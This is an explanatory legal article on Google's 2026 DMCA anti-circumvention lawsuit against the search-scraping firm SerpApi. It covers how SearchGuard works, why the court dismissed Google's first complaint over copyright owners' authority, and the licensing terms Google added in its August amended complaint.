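# Google's August 2026 amendment of its SerpApi lawsuit to add content licensing terms

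## What does SerpApi do, and which law does Google say it breaks?

On August 10, 2026, Google filed an amended complaint against SerpApi, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells Google's search results. A federal judge had dismissed the first complaint three weeks earlier. Search Engine Journal reported that the new one adds terms from Google's licensing contracts for content on its results pages. Google says those terms prove that copyright owners permitted it to run SearchGuard, its anti-bot system.

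SerpApi gets its data by scraping, which means collecting content from web pages automatically and in bulk. Google's case rests on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, which forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The parties disagree about whether copyright law penalises a company that gets past Google's attempts to block bots, though nobody in the case denies that Google may try to block them. Much of the dispute now depends on the phrase "with the authority of the copyright owner" in the statute.

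### SerpApi's business

Julien Khaleghy founded SerpApi in 2017. He told The Information for *Meet the Google-Scraping Startup Used by ChatGPT, Cursor and Perplexity* that the idea came from an attempt to train an AI model for a calorie-counting app, which required a faster way to download pictures of food from Google Images. The company now sells application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. A customer's software sends a query and, optionally, a location. SerpApi runs the search on Google and returns the results page separated into labelled fields for links, prices, ratings, thumbnails, and the contents of the Knowledge Panel, the information box Google shows beside some results.

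SerpApi's *Plans and Pricing* lists a free plan with 250 searches a month and paid plans from $25 a month for 1,000 searches to $106,050 for 54 million. A search therefore costs 2.5 cents on the smallest paid plan and about 0.2 cents on the largest. Plans that cost $150 a month or more include a "U.S. Legal Shield", under which SerpApi assumes up to $2 million of liability for the scraping itself. The shield does not cover customers who use the data or the service illegally, and SerpApi's *Google Search API* page lists DMCA violations among the illegal uses.

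The same page lists Nvidia, Adobe, Uber, Perplexity and the United Nations among SerpApi's customers. Khaleghy told The Information that AI startups bring in around 40% of the business, not counting companies with confidentiality agreements. Marketers who want to see how high their sites rank on Google bring in another 40%, he said, and the rest comes from miscellaneous uses, such as banks running background checks on their customers. The Information also reported that OpenAI used SerpApi to keep ChatGPT's answers up to date, and Search Engine Land listed the topics as news, sports and finance. Khaleghy would not comment on whether OpenAI was a customer.

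People pay SerpApi for search results that anyone can open in a browser mainly because Google has the world's largest index of the web and offers no API for its results, according to Ars Technica's report on the lawsuit, *Google lobs lawsuit at search result scraping firm SerpApi*. A developer who wants Google's ranking in machine-readable form, thousands of times a day, must therefore either scrape Google or buy from someone who does. Chatbots, for example, need search results to find the pages they summarise.

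Google itself built its business on automatically collecting other people's web pages, but it says its crawler follows robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Google's own robots.txt puts its search results off limits. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado (2025), wrote that Google honours websites' directives while scrapers like SerpApi override them. In the August version of the lawsuit, Google added that SerpApi also makes no contracts with licensors, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms* (2026). SerpApi (2026) answered the point about directives in a blog post that called Google "the largest scraper in the world" and said it had copied the web without asking.

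Both sides are partly right. Robots.txt works by exclusion, so a site that publishes no instructions gets crawled, and calling that "permission" is a stretch. But a site can turn Google's crawler away, and Google alleges that SerpApi ignores such refusals. The comparison matters less to the lawsuit than the companies' attention to it suggests, because liability under Section 1201 does not depend on which company crawls more considerately.

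### SearchGuard and the complaint of December 2025

Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 and says it took tens of thousands of hours of work and millions of dollars to develop. Google's *Complaint* (2025), filed on December 19, explains how it works. When a query comes from a source Google does not recognise, Google's computers send back code in JavaScript, the programming language that web browsers run. The browser runs the code and returns specific information about itself and its user. Google calls sending the code a "challenge" and the browser's response a "solve". An ordinary browser completes this exchange without the user noticing. Software that submits queries on a massive scale typically cannot, and SearchGuard then withholds the results page. SearchGuard also uses CAPTCHAs, tests that ask visitors to show that they are human.

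Google alleges that SearchGuard blocked SerpApi at first, but that SerpApi soon found ways to make its automated queries look like they came from human users.

SearchGuard protects the whole results page, whatever it contains. This complicates a copyright claim because a results page consists largely of links. Google therefore emphasized the content that it licenses from others and shows alongside the links, especially the photographs in Knowledge Panels. It gave the example of a search for the baseball player Willie Mays, which brings up a panel with a licensed photograph. It also cited product pictures in Google Shopping and images and reviews in Google Maps. Google noted that SerpApi advertises a service specifically for extracting Knowledge Panels.

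The figures in the complaint are so far allegations. Google estimates that SerpApi sends it hundreds of millions of artificial search requests each day, and that the volume grew by as much as 25,000% (251-fold) in two years. Google also alleges billions of separate acts of circumvention. The complaint repeats a report that SerpApi earns a few million dollars a year, which seems low for that much traffic. At the lowest price on SerpApi's list, 200 million searches a day would bring in about $140 million a year. Part of the gap may come from how SerpApi counts searches. It charges one credit for a response whether that holds 100 results or none, and since September 2025, when Google stopped serving 100 results at once, a tool has needed ten requests to collect as many results as one request used to return. But even one paid search for every ten requests would bring in about $14 million a year.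 The traffic estimate or the revenue report may be well off, or large customers may pay much less than the listed price.

Google claims four kinds of harm:

1. the cost of answering billions of automated queries, which earn it no revenue;
2. damage to its investment in licensed content, which SerpApi passes on to services that pay nothing for it;
3. the threat to its relations with licensors, who look to Google to prevent misappropriation of what it displays;
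4. the expense of building and improving its defences.

The first and last of these would be just as large if results pages contained no copyrighted pictures. Only the middle two involve copyright, and they are harder to quantify. Google doesn't have to quantify them, however, because the DMCA lets it claim statutory damages, a sum fixed by law in place of proven loss, of $200 to $2,500 for each violation. SerpApi calculates that this would come to trillions of dollars. Google concedes that SerpApi could never pay, and argues that the court should therefore grant an injunction, ordering SerpApi to stop, and have the technology destroyed.

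### What Section 1201 forbids

Congress passed Section 1201 to encourage copyright owners to put their works online. In a legal overview, the U.S. Copyright Office describes a bargain in which owners give greater access to digital works in return for legal protection against unauthorised access. Lawsuits under the section have often concerned DVDs and video games, where a single owner controls both the work and the lock on it, which is encryption or something similar.

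The full text appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*. Subsection (a)(1)(A) bans the circumvention of any technological measure that "effectively controls access" to something under US copyright protection. Subsection (a)(3) then defines the main terms. Put together, they require a plaintiff to show four things:

1. There is a work that copyright protects.
2. A technological measure effectively controls access to that work. It does so if, in the ordinary course of its operation, a person can reach the work only by applying information, a process or a treatment "with the authority of the copyright owner".
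3. The defendant circumvented the measure. Descrambling and decrypting count, and so does any other way to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it.
4. The defendant did this without the copyright owner's authority.

A measure can "effectively" control access even if it is easy to bypass. The definition is based on what the measure requires of people in ordinary operation, so a measure that one company has learned to bypass may still meet it.

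The copyright owner's authority matters to two elements of the claim: the second requires it for a measure to count as an access control, and the fourth requires that the defendant acted without it. In its original complaint, Google addressed the fourth element by alleging that SerpApi had no authorisation from the relevant rights holders. It offered almost nothing on the second. It explained that a browser must supply information to get through SearchGuard, which covers half of the definition of an access control. For the other half, it relied on the word "authorized" in the phrase "authorized application of information", without identifying who had authorised what. The statute leaves some room for argument, because the phrase about authority grammatically modifies the application of information, not the deployment of the access control. Google has maintained that a company deploying an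 access control needs no permission from copyright owners. The judge rejected that reading in July, and Google amended its complaint in response.

Google's second claim comes under subsection (a)(2), which is aimed at suppliers. It forbids anyone to manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide or otherwise traffic in a technology or service for circumvention. A service is covered if its primary design or purpose is to circumvent, if it has only limited commercial significance apart from that, or if the supplier markets it knowing that buyers will use it to circumvent. Google relied on the second and third conditions, and quoted at length from marketing in which SerpApi promises customers that they need not worry about Google blocking them. The problem of authority applies to this claim too, because the trafficking ban covers only tools aimed at a measure that "effectively controls access".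 The same definition therefore governs both claims, and both have so far failed.

(Section 1201 has a further trafficking ban, in subsection (b), for measures that protect an owner's rights in a work, such as the right to copy it. The definition there lacks the phrase "with the authority of the copyright owner". Google did not sue under it.)

### Why Google did not sue for infringement

A copyright infringement claim concerns what someone does with a work, such as copying, distributing or publicly displaying it, while Section 1201(a) concerns how they gained access to it. Section 1201(a) does not mention copying, and a plaintiff need not show which individual photographs the defendant's output reproduced. Subsection (c) preserves the defences to infringement, including fair use, which permits some unlicensed uses of a work, but it does not make fair use a defence to circumvention. This is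 a real difficulty for SerpApi, which has said that its business stays within fair use principles.

The stronger reason concerns who may sue. Under US law, only the owner of an exclusive right in a work can sue for its infringement. Google licenses the photographs in its Knowledge Panels and does not claim to own them. SerpApi describes the licences as non-exclusive, meaning that the licensors keep ownership and may license others as well. A company with only such licences cannot sue for infringement. Section 1203 of the DMCA, by contrast, allows a suit by "any person injured" by a violation of Section 1201. Jenner & Block's *Google's Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201's Expansive Reach* lists who may sue among the questions that have long divided courts in this field, so Google was taking a risk. The approach has worked so far. The judge in Google's case accepted in July that the law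 protects more than copyright owners, and a New York court took the same view days later in a separate suit by the discussion site Reddit against SerpApi, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains.

Google could also have sued for breach of contract. Its terms of service forbid automated access that violates its robots.txt instructions, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Files DMCA Suit Targeting SerpApi's SERP Scraping* notes that earlier scraping cases often relied on such terms. Google cited its terms in the complaint but made no claim under them. A contract claim would have required Google to prove that SerpApi had agreed to the terms and that Google had suffered a loss. Section 1201 instead allows a fixed sum for each violation and a ban on the service itself.

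This choice makes Google depend on other people's permission. A film studio that encrypts its own DVDs already has the copyright owner's authority because it owns the copyright. Google has to get that authority from someone else and show the court that it did.

### SerpApi's answer

SerpApi first responded publicly in January 2026, through its new general counsel, Chad Anson. The company said it gives programs access to pages that anyone can already see in a standard browser, without bypassing logins or opening private accounts. It described SearchGuard as a traffic management tool that Google wants the law to treat like a password. If courts agreed, SerpApi argued, any website could put a traffic filter in front of public information and use copyright law against anyone who got past it. Anson added that a federal court had already found that Google holds an unlawful monopoly in general search,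 and that the lawsuit would raise its rivals' costs.

In February, SerpApi discussed the law in more detail in a blog post accompanying its first motion to dismiss. Its strongest argument, which later proved important, was that Google does not own what it displays and cannot assert the rights of owners who never asked it to. Its claim that it circumvents nothing is weaker. SerpApi quoted the statutory definition without the closing phrase about the copyright owner's authority. It then drew attention to the words "descramble", "decrypt" and "impair", but not to "avoid" and "bypass", which fit Google's allegations. SerpApi also said Google had admitted that SearchGuard exists to protect advertising revenue. Google did complain that automated queries earn it nothing, but in the next paragraph it listed protecting licensed content among SearchGuard's purposes.

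SerpApi also relied on two earlier cases. In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the judge in Google's case, warned against "information monopolies" over public data. That case concerned a law against computer hacking, so it helps SerpApi more on policy than on the meaning of the DMCA. The second case, a Sixth Circuit decision about Lexmark's printers, reasoned that a lock on the back door does not control access to a house whose front door is open. SerpApi argues that the original websites are the open front door, because the underlying information remains available there. This argument works well for links and for snippets, the short extracts that Google shows from web pages. It applies less clearly to a photograph that Google pays to display, because much depends on whether the owner has made the same picture available to anyone elsewhere.

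### How a motion to dismiss works

No court has yet decided whether any of Google's allegations are true. SerpApi responded to the complaint with a motion to dismiss under Rule 12(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A judge grants such a motion when the facts alleged in the complaint would not break the law even if they were true. The judge weighs no evidence at this stage, but accepts the factual allegations as true and reads them in the light most favourable to the plaintiff. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024), where Google's case is also pending, stated this rule in a suit by book authors against OpenAI.

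The limits on what a judge must assume in the plaintiff's favor come mainly from Bell Atlantic v. Twombly, a 2007 Supreme Court decision. SerpApi (2026) built its motion against the amended complaint around these limits. A judge need not accept a legal conclusion presented as a fact, and the alleged facts must plausibly suggest a violation, not merely be consistent with one. So the judge must assume that SearchGuard sends a challenge to unfamiliar browsers, which is a factual allegation, but not that it "effectively controls access" within the meaning of Section 1201, which is a legal question for the court to decide.

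A judge who grants the motion can dismiss a claim with leave to amend, which lets the plaintiff correct and refile it, usually by a deadline. The judge can also dismiss it with prejudice, which ends the claim permanently, at least in that court. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did both in July, when she barred Google from reviving its claims over results without copyrighted content and gave it 21 days to amend the rest. Google filed on the last day. On November 9, she found the amended version deficient but allowed one more attempt by November 30. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) reported that the case would otherwise end with prejudice.

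The judge has paused discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. SerpApi therefore cannot demand to see the licences on which Google now relies, and Google did not attach them to its amended complaint. The court has had to work from Google's descriptions of them. Google presents those descriptions as facts, which the judge would have to accept, but SerpApi calls them legal conclusions, which she may disregard.

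## Why did the court dismiss Google's first complaint in July 2026?

Chief Judge Gonzalez Rogers granted SerpApi's motion to dismiss on July 20, 2026, five months after SerpApi filed it. She held that many search results contain nothing that copyright protects, and that a system guarding such results is not an access control under Section 1201. Where a result does include a copyrighted picture, Google had not shown that the picture's owner gave permission for SearchGuard. This part of the case might have survived if Google's first complaint had included facts about the terms of its licences, but it contained none.

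### Results with and without copyrighted content

The first problem was how Google described its search results. According to PPC Land (2026), Google called them compilations of public information that "often" come with a Knowledge Panel, which "may contain some copyrighted content". It did not allege that every page has a panel, or that every panel contains protected material. The judge took this as an admission that some results contain copyrighted material and others do not. For results without any, both the circumvention claim and the trafficking claim failed as a matter of law. She dismissed the claims over those results without leave to amend, because redrafting the complaint could not change what the pages contained.

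Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave Google 21 days to amend its claim for results with "a copyrighted component", according to the order quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google's DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* (2026). Whether results qualify therefore varies by query. A search for Willie Mays may return copyrighted material while a search for a plumber's phone number may not, although SearchGuard treats both alike. If Google won, it would presumably have to identify which of SerpApi's queries returned copyrighted material, and the statutory damages would shrink accordingly.

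Some press accounts made the permanent dismissal look clearer than it is. The Next Web's *Google scraped the web to build itself* reported that the judge had classed web addresses, snippets and index data as public facts. But according to the published quotations from the order, the claims fail "to the extent that" the results contain no copyrighted content, which does not settle whether a particular snippet is copyrighted. PPC Land described the surviving claims as confined to Knowledge Panels, though a copyrighted component could also be a merchant's photograph or a long enough extract from somebody's post. Google relied on this possibility in August, when it added Reddit posts to its complaint.

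### Whose permission, and for what?

The rest of the case depended on how to read the phrase "with the authority of the copyright owner" in the definition of an access control. The phrase can describe either what a visitor does to reach the work or who set up the access control.

A DVD player applies a key to descramble a film, and the studio has authorised it to do so. Read grammatically, the phrase describes someone applying information with the owner's authority, as the player does, regardless of who installed the protection. This reading supports Google's argument that it needed no owner's permission to run SearchGuard. Reddit (2026) took the same position in its suit against SerpApi, arguing that copyright holders need not have a role in "designing, implementing, or operating" the measure.

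The grammar favours this reading, but it helps Google less than it seems to, because the visitor must still act with the owner's authority. Google would need facts suggesting that a person whose browser solves the challenge does so with the permission of the photographer or agency whose picture appears. A licence to show a picture to the public may well imply that the public may look at it. But if the owner is content for anyone to look by any means, then only Google has distinguished authorised from unauthorised visitors, and the statute refers to the owner's authority, not the website's.

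SerpApi read the phrase as applying to the access control itself. Its chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, wrote in SerpApi's February blog post that only a copyright holder can authorise access controls. PPC Land (2026) reported that SerpApi noted in its motion that the words "authority" and "copyright owner" did not appear in Google's complaint. SerpApi added that Google does not communicate with the author of a LinkedIn post when it scrapes LinkedIn, so the author cannot have authorised anything. For the pictures that Google does license, SerpApi argued that a non-exclusive right to display a work does not include the power to authorise an access control over it.

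The judge adopted SerpApi's reading. She cited MDY v. Blizzard, a 2010 Ninth Circuit decision about a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, for the rule that the copyright owner must put the measure in place or authorise someone else to do so. Ninth Circuit decisions bind her, but the facts of that case differ considerably from Google's. Blizzard owned the game it was protecting, so the case did not test whether a company may restrict access to other people's work.

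A better practical argument supports her reading. If a website needed nobody's permission, it could put other people's work behind a bot filter and claim damages from anyone who got past it, even if the owners wanted their work to circulate freely. A scraper could still defend itself by pointing to the owner's consent, since circumvention means acting without it, but few scrapers have express consent from everyone whose words they collect.

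Google's fallback argument was that its licences to display the images implied that the owners had authorised it to control access to them. The judge left open whether a licence could do this, but held that Google had pleaded no facts about the terms, and that without them she could not "reasonably infer that such license agreements grant Google authorization" to control access. Her reasoning seems sound, because an agency that licenses a photograph to Google may want Google to keep bots away from it, have no view about bots, or want the photograph seen as widely as possible.

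To cure the defect, Google had to allege facts suggesting that "copyright owners authorized the implementation of SearchGuard", according to the order as quoted in SerpApi's August motion. SerpApi argued that only the text of the contracts would suffice. The quoted words do not require this, since a party can allege facts about a contract without reproducing it. The judge also did not specify how closely the permission had to match the technology. Soon afterwards, Loeb & Loeb report, a New York court held that an owner need only authorise access controls broadly.

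### The arguments SerpApi lost

SerpApi raised seven legal questions in its 31-page motion. It needed to win on only one or two, and the judge rejected most of its other arguments.

The first concerned standing, meaning whether the statute allows a plaintiff like Google to sue. SerpApi relied on Lexmark v. Static Control, a 2014 Supreme Court decision under which a plaintiff's injury must fall within the "zone of interests" that a law protects. Google had complained of infrastructure costs and of queries that earn no advertising revenue, and SerpApi said the DMCA was not written to redress either. It argued that allowing a website operator to sue would be like allowing a locksmith to sue because there happened to be a book in the house.

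MediaPost's *Google Battles SerpApi Over Scraping* reports that Google's April 6 opposition stressed the harm to its investment in licensed content and to its relationships with licensors. Google also relied on the DMCA's remedy for anyone injured by a violation, and the judge agreed that this includes more than owners and exclusive licensees. Google may therefore sue without owning any of the content on the page, but it can win only if the owners gave their authority. These rules are consistent because the first concerns who was harmed and the second concerns what counts as a technological protection measure, but in practice the second removes much of the first's benefit to Google.

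SerpApi also argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to material that is available elsewhere on the web. It cited an earlier Sixth Circuit ruling in the Lexmark dispute, which is the source of the comparison with a locked back door and an open front door. (Khaleghy's blog post credits the comparison to a different case, Impression Products v. Lexmark.) Lexmark had accused a chip maker of circumventing the authentication between its printers and their toner cartridges, but anyone who bought a printer could read the printer's software directly from its memory without going through the authentication.

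The judge did not accept SerpApi's comparison to Lexmark as a reason to dismiss. In its August motion, SerpApi lists its remaining February arguments as ones "which the Court rejected" and repeats them only to preserve them. The comparison is weak at this stage of a case because a buyer of a Lexmark printer already had the unlocked software, while nobody has yet established that each picture Google licenses is also free to view on another page. A judge who must read the complaint in Google's favour can hardly assume that it is.

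SerpApi's lawyers tried to show how little SearchGuard protects by using an example from Google's complaint. They reproduced the Willie Mays panel, including its photograph, and noted that they had taken it from a screenshot in the complaint without visiting google.com. They called SearchGuard "ephemeral" because anyone can copy and forward a result once it is on the screen. That is true, but Section 1201(a) covers access to a work, not what happens to it afterwards.

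SerpApi also argued that Google built SearchGuard to protect its advertising revenue, not copyright. It said the system works across the whole domain and blocks bots whether a page holds a licensed photograph or only links, and that Google had named it "SearchGuard", not "CopyrightGuard". Accounts differ on how the judge responded. PPC Land's closing summary lists SearchGuard's purpose, regulating automated access, as one of her reasons for dismissal. SerpApi lists only the missing copyrighted content and the missing permission among the grounds on which it won. SerpApi's account is more believable because it would gain from claiming a finding about SearchGuard's purpose. The judge's decision to let Google amend also supports SerpApi's account. Letting Google add facts about permission would have made little sense if a system that guards everything on a page for commercial reasons could never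 be an access control.

SerpApi argued that it circumvents nothing because it is let in rather than breaking in. It said Google accused it only of solving SearchGuard's challenges, spreading its requests over many IP addresses and imitating browsers that people control. SerpApi compared this to knocking on the door in a mask, not drilling through the wall. Google replied that SerpApi uses "fake browsers" and submits fraudulent solutions to the challenges, which it called exactly what the DMCA outlaws.

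SerpApi cited hiQ v. LinkedIn, a 2022 decision on whether a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles had accessed a computer "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the comparison with breaking and entering does not apply to websites open to everyone. But Section 1201 also covers bypassing, and a visitor can bypass a check at the door of a building that is open to the public. The judge found that Google had adequately alleged circumvention by describing how SerpApi disguises automated queries as human ones and passes a solved challenge on to other browsers that never solved one.

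The judge ruled on the complaint and did not decide what SerpApi did. The Next Web overstates the ruling in Google's favor when it says she "agreed" that SerpApi's methods are circumvention. If the case goes further, SerpApi can still dispute the facts, and Google would have to prove them.

The December 2025 ruling in Ziff Davis v. OpenAI is a useful contrast. Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable and CNET, had accused OpenAI of ignoring robots.txt instructions to stay away from its articles. Judge Sidney Stein compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass" (quoted in Sookman, 2025). A crawler can get past such a file by disregarding the request, without supplying any information. Three days after the ruling, the judge refused to let Ziff Davis amend its complaint to allege that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default and that OpenAI had reconfigured its own to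 ignore it. He reasoned that the file would still have no effect on any crawler whose maker chose not to obey it.

SerpApi made the same comparison to a sign on a lawn, but only in response to Google's allegation that SerpApi disregards robots.txt. The comparison is harder to apply to SearchGuard, because Google says SearchGuard withholds the page until the browser sends something back. Google therefore alleged a real barrier, which Ziff Davis lacked, but it did not have the copyright owners' authority, which Ziff Davis had because it was suing over its own articles.

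Finally, SerpApi argued that the trafficking claim requires a defendant to "sell" circumvention technology. The judge disagreed, holding that making the technology or providing it as a service is enough. This follows from the statute's list of forbidden acts. Requiring a sale would also have left a large gap, because a company could keep its circumvention software to itself and charge only for what the software fetched.

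The judge's reasons for dismissal did not depend on SerpApi's most quoted figure, $7.06 trillion. Khaleghy calculated this as the minimum statutory damages, which at $200 a violation implies about 35 billion violations. At the maximum of $2,500 each, damages would be about $88 trillion, far more than the US economy produces in a year. SerpApi cited the $7.06 trillion figure as evidence that Congress could not have meant the law to apply to search results, but it may equally be evidence that Congress did not foresee anyone committing billions of violations.

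### Reactions and the limits on the next round

Both companies claimed success. SerpApi (2026) called the ruling a win for "all who depend on an open internet" and said the court had rejected Google's attempt to control access to public pages. That is true for pages without copyrighted content, but the judge left open the possibility that other pages are behind an access control even if anyone can view them in a browser. Google's spokesperson, José Castañeda, said the company was pleased that the court had "rejected nearly all of SerpApi's legal arguments" and would amend its complaint. The court did reject nearly all of them, but the arguments it accepted were enough to defeat both of Google's claims.

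Meredith Rose, a DMCA specialist at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, thought the ruling had put Google in "a little bit of a corner". Google does not license everything in its Knowledge Panels, so she argued that the more it insists they are full of copyrighted material, the more it invites the owners of the unlicensed material to sue Google for scraping. The risk is real, but Google can avoid it by basing its claim on works it pays for, since it needs only some protected works. In August it relied only on content that it says it licenses, which narrowed its case.

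The judge also ruled on discovery. SerpApi had asked in March to pause it, while Google wanted an order compelling SerpApi to respond to its requests. She denied Google's request and halted discovery until she had dealt with any amended complaint. Google therefore could not obtain records of how SerpApi's software gets past SearchGuard, but it had already alleged enough about that. The facts missing from its complaint concerned its own licences, and it could plead those from its own documents.

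SerpApi was also more limited in its second motion to dismiss. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a defendant generally may not raise a defence in a second motion to dismiss if it could have raised it in the first, although it can still argue later in the case that the complaint states no valid claim. SerpApi's August motion therefore dealt almost entirely with what Google had added about permission.

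## Which licensing terms did Google add in August 2026?

Google explained in its amended complaint how it got copyright owners' permission to run SearchGuard. Four new paragraphs, numbered 30 to 33, describe contracts with an unnamed "prominent licensing partner", a second unnamed content provider and Reddit, as well as Google's own Privacy Policy. Paragraph 44, also new, asserts that Google has permission if the law requires it. The amended complaint is 15 pages long, two more than the December original, and makes the same two claims under Section 1201.

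Google begins paragraph 30 by saying that copyright holders have authorised it to use access controls like SearchGuard on the content they license, "and in some cases insisted that Google do so", as quoted by PPC Land (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Amends Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Licensed Content* (2026) quotes a similar allegation, that licensing partners "expressly requested that Google prevent unauthorized access to licensed content". Neither statement names a licensor or a contract, so Google's claim that it had permission depends on the specific terms that follow.

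News reports put many of those terms in quotation marks, but the wording comes from Google's descriptions of the contracts, not the contracts themselves. PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open* (2026) refers to "the clauses Google quotes", but SerpApi told the court that Google had neither filed the three contracts nor quoted their operative terms. The Privacy Policy is public, and SerpApi filed a copy.

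| Source of permission | What Google says it requires | Google's inference | Party named? | Contract quoted or filed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prominent licensing partner", in agreements dating back to 2017 | Commercially reasonable efforts to safeguard licensed content against unauthorised third-party access | A duty to protect content includes permission to use technology that protects it | No | No |
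| Another "major content provider" | Third parties must not be able to download the licensed content | Google needs technical controls to prevent downloads, so the provider has authorised them | No | No |
| Reddit | Google must not enable third parties to extract and sell the content; Reddit later asked for technical measures | Google may block what it must not enable, and Reddit wanted it to | Yes | No |
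| Google's Privacy Policy | Google will protect users' uploads from unauthorised access | Users have authorised the measures by which Google keeps this promise | Google's own policy; no particular user named | Not a contract with a licensor; SerpApi filed a copy |

### The two unnamed licensors

Google says its prominent licensing partner "holds copyrights to millions of works". Under their agreement, Google is "not only authorized, it is obligated" to make commercially reasonable efforts to protect the partner's content. Google reasons that a company required to protect something must also be allowed to use the ordinary means of protecting it.

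This is generally sensible. "Commercially reasonable efforts" describes how hard a party must try and usually lets it choose the method, so Google would not need a clause that mentions SearchGuard. However, the duty covers only "unauthorized" access, and Google did not say how the contract defines that word. SerpApi's main objection to this source is that the term may have nothing to do with bots visiting a public website.

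Versions of the agreement go back to 2017, which helps Google because it means Google did not obtain the promise after SerpApi pointed out that Google had pleaded no permission. But SearchGuard did not exist until January 2025, so for about eight years Google presumably met its duty to this partner by other means, or the partner did not object. That makes it harder to argue that the contract required SearchGuard in particular, though a contract can permit a measure without requiring it. PPC Land also noted that the long history raises the question of which works the agreement covered at the time of each alleged circumvention.

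Google describes the second licensor's terms in a single sentence. It says that Google must ensure that this provider's content "will not be available for download by third parties", and that the provider is "thereby authorizing the implementation of technical access controls". The part beginning with "thereby" is a legal conclusion that Google draws from the contract. As Google describes it, the duty to prevent downloads is stricter than the first licensor's requirement, because Google must achieve a result rather than just make an effort. It is also further from the statute, because the provider restricts downloading while Section 1201(a) concerns access, and SerpApi argues that the two are different.

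Google could leave out the names because the judge had asked about permission, not who the licensors were. It may also have wanted to keep commercial terms confidential. But without a name or a description of the content, neither SerpApi nor the court could check whether the licensor owned the works or whether any of them appeared in search results.

### Reddit's contract and its request for technical measures

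In its original December complaint, Google mentioned Reddit once, as a content partner that had already sued SerpApi. In the amended August complaint, Google devoted two paragraphs to its licensing agreement with Reddit, which Google says covers both Reddit's own content and its users' posts. The companies announced their partnership in February 2024, and press reports put its value at roughly $60 million a year.

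According to Google, the agreement requires it "not to enable third parties to extract and independently commercialize" the content Reddit licenses. Google says this makes clear that it may use mechanisms like SearchGuard to stop such behaviour. This inference is more direct than the one from downloads to access controls, because Google accuses SerpApi of extracting content and selling it. Yet a promise not to enable something is weaker than a promise to prevent it. Google's inference is strongest if leaving search results open to bots counts as "enabling" them. If the term only forbids Google from offering Reddit's content to resellers itself, Google could comply without blocking anyone.

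SerpApi exaggerated when it complained that Google "does not even paraphrase" the Reddit agreement, because later in the same motion it quotes the sentence about extraction and calls it a paraphrase. But SerpApi is right that Google relied partly on Reddit's description. Google quoted Reddit's amended complaint in New York, in which Reddit said it "has always authorized its partners, including Google, to protect" content from misuse and unauthorised access. Google inserted the word "licensed" in brackets before "content".

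Reddit's sentence has some value as evidence because it comes from the company that granted the licence. For the other two contracts, Google offered only its own account of what its licensors wanted. But Reddit wrote the sentence for a lawsuit against SerpApi in which it also relied on SearchGuard, so it had as much reason as Google to say it had given permission. Reddit also did not quote the agreement.

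Paragraph 32 describes a request Reddit made outside the contract. Google says that when Reddit suspected scrapers of taking the content it had licensed to Google, it "specifically asked Google to employ technical measures". Of everything Google added, this comes closest to what the judge had asked for, because a licensor that requests technical measures against scrapers has plainly agreed to some of them, whereas a general duty to safeguard content could refer to many other things.

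Neither PPC Land nor SerpApi reports when Reddit made the request. If Reddit asked before January 2025, SearchGuard may have been Google's response. If it asked later, Reddit was approving or trying to strengthen an existing system, and Google would need the contract to cover the earlier months. SerpApi also objects that a conversation cannot change the rights granted in a written agreement.

Google also asserts that Reddit can give permission for access controls over its own works and over those "that Reddit's users licensed to it". Google needed a claim like this because Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts.

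### The Privacy Policy

Google's search results also include photographs and reviews that users upload. No agency negotiates licences for these users, so Google cited its Privacy Policy, which it says they accept when they use its services. It describes the policy as a promise to protect uploaded content from "unauthorized access" and generally to let users remove it. Google says SearchGuard is one way it tries to keep that promise.

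Google describes the three contracts as containing demands that licensors made of it. The Privacy Policy contains promises that Google made to its users, and Google needs to show that these also give it the users' permission. It argues that users accept the promises by using the service, and that accepting them authorises whatever Google reasonably does to keep them. SerpApi rejects both claims, arguing that the policy is a notice about personal data and not a copyright licence.

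In a new sentence in paragraph 21, Google gives a reason why users might want bots kept out. It says that SerpApi has no agreements with rights holders "to honor deletions or removals of content". If someone deletes a photograph that Google displays, Google can stop showing it, but a copy that SerpApi has already sold to a customer may remain in use. This makes it more plausible that users would approve of SearchGuard if Google asked them. But the statute requires the owner's authority, and Google's reason does not show that anybody gave permission.

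Google had not used this argument before the July ruling, so the judge had not considered it.

### Why paragraph 44 is conditional

Google did not concede that it needed authorization from copyright holders. Paragraph 44 begins "To the extent Google needs authorization from copyright holders" to run a measure like SearchGuard, and continues that Google "had and has such authorization". Search Engine Journal explained that with this qualifier, Google maintains its position that a company deploying an access control needs no permission. The judge had rejected that position in July.

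US plaintiffs often plead in the alternative like this. Google had to meet the judge's interpretation of the statute to continue its case in her court, but it may want to challenge that interpretation on appeal. If Google had simply said that the law required permission and that it had permission, it would have undercut that appeal. The two positions are also compatible, since a company can have permission it believes it does not need.

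The condition fits awkwardly with the claim that Google's contracts supply the permission. SerpApi argued that it would be "anomalous" for Google to seek anyone's permission to block bots from its own website, since Google most likely believes it already has the right to. If Google has always believed this, it had little reason to negotiate for such permission when it signed its licences. Google would have to answer that the licensors wanted the protection for their own reasons, and that the permission came with the duty they imposed. That is possible, particularly for a large picture agency, but it depends on the contracts' terms.

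The phrase "had and has" also covers both the past and the present. Google must show past permission to get damages for circumvention that has already happened, and continuing permission to get an injunction against future circumvention.

### What else Google changed

SerpApi published a marked-up comparison of the two complaints. The comparison software counted 163 changes, including 93 additions and 65 deletions (PPC Land, 2026).

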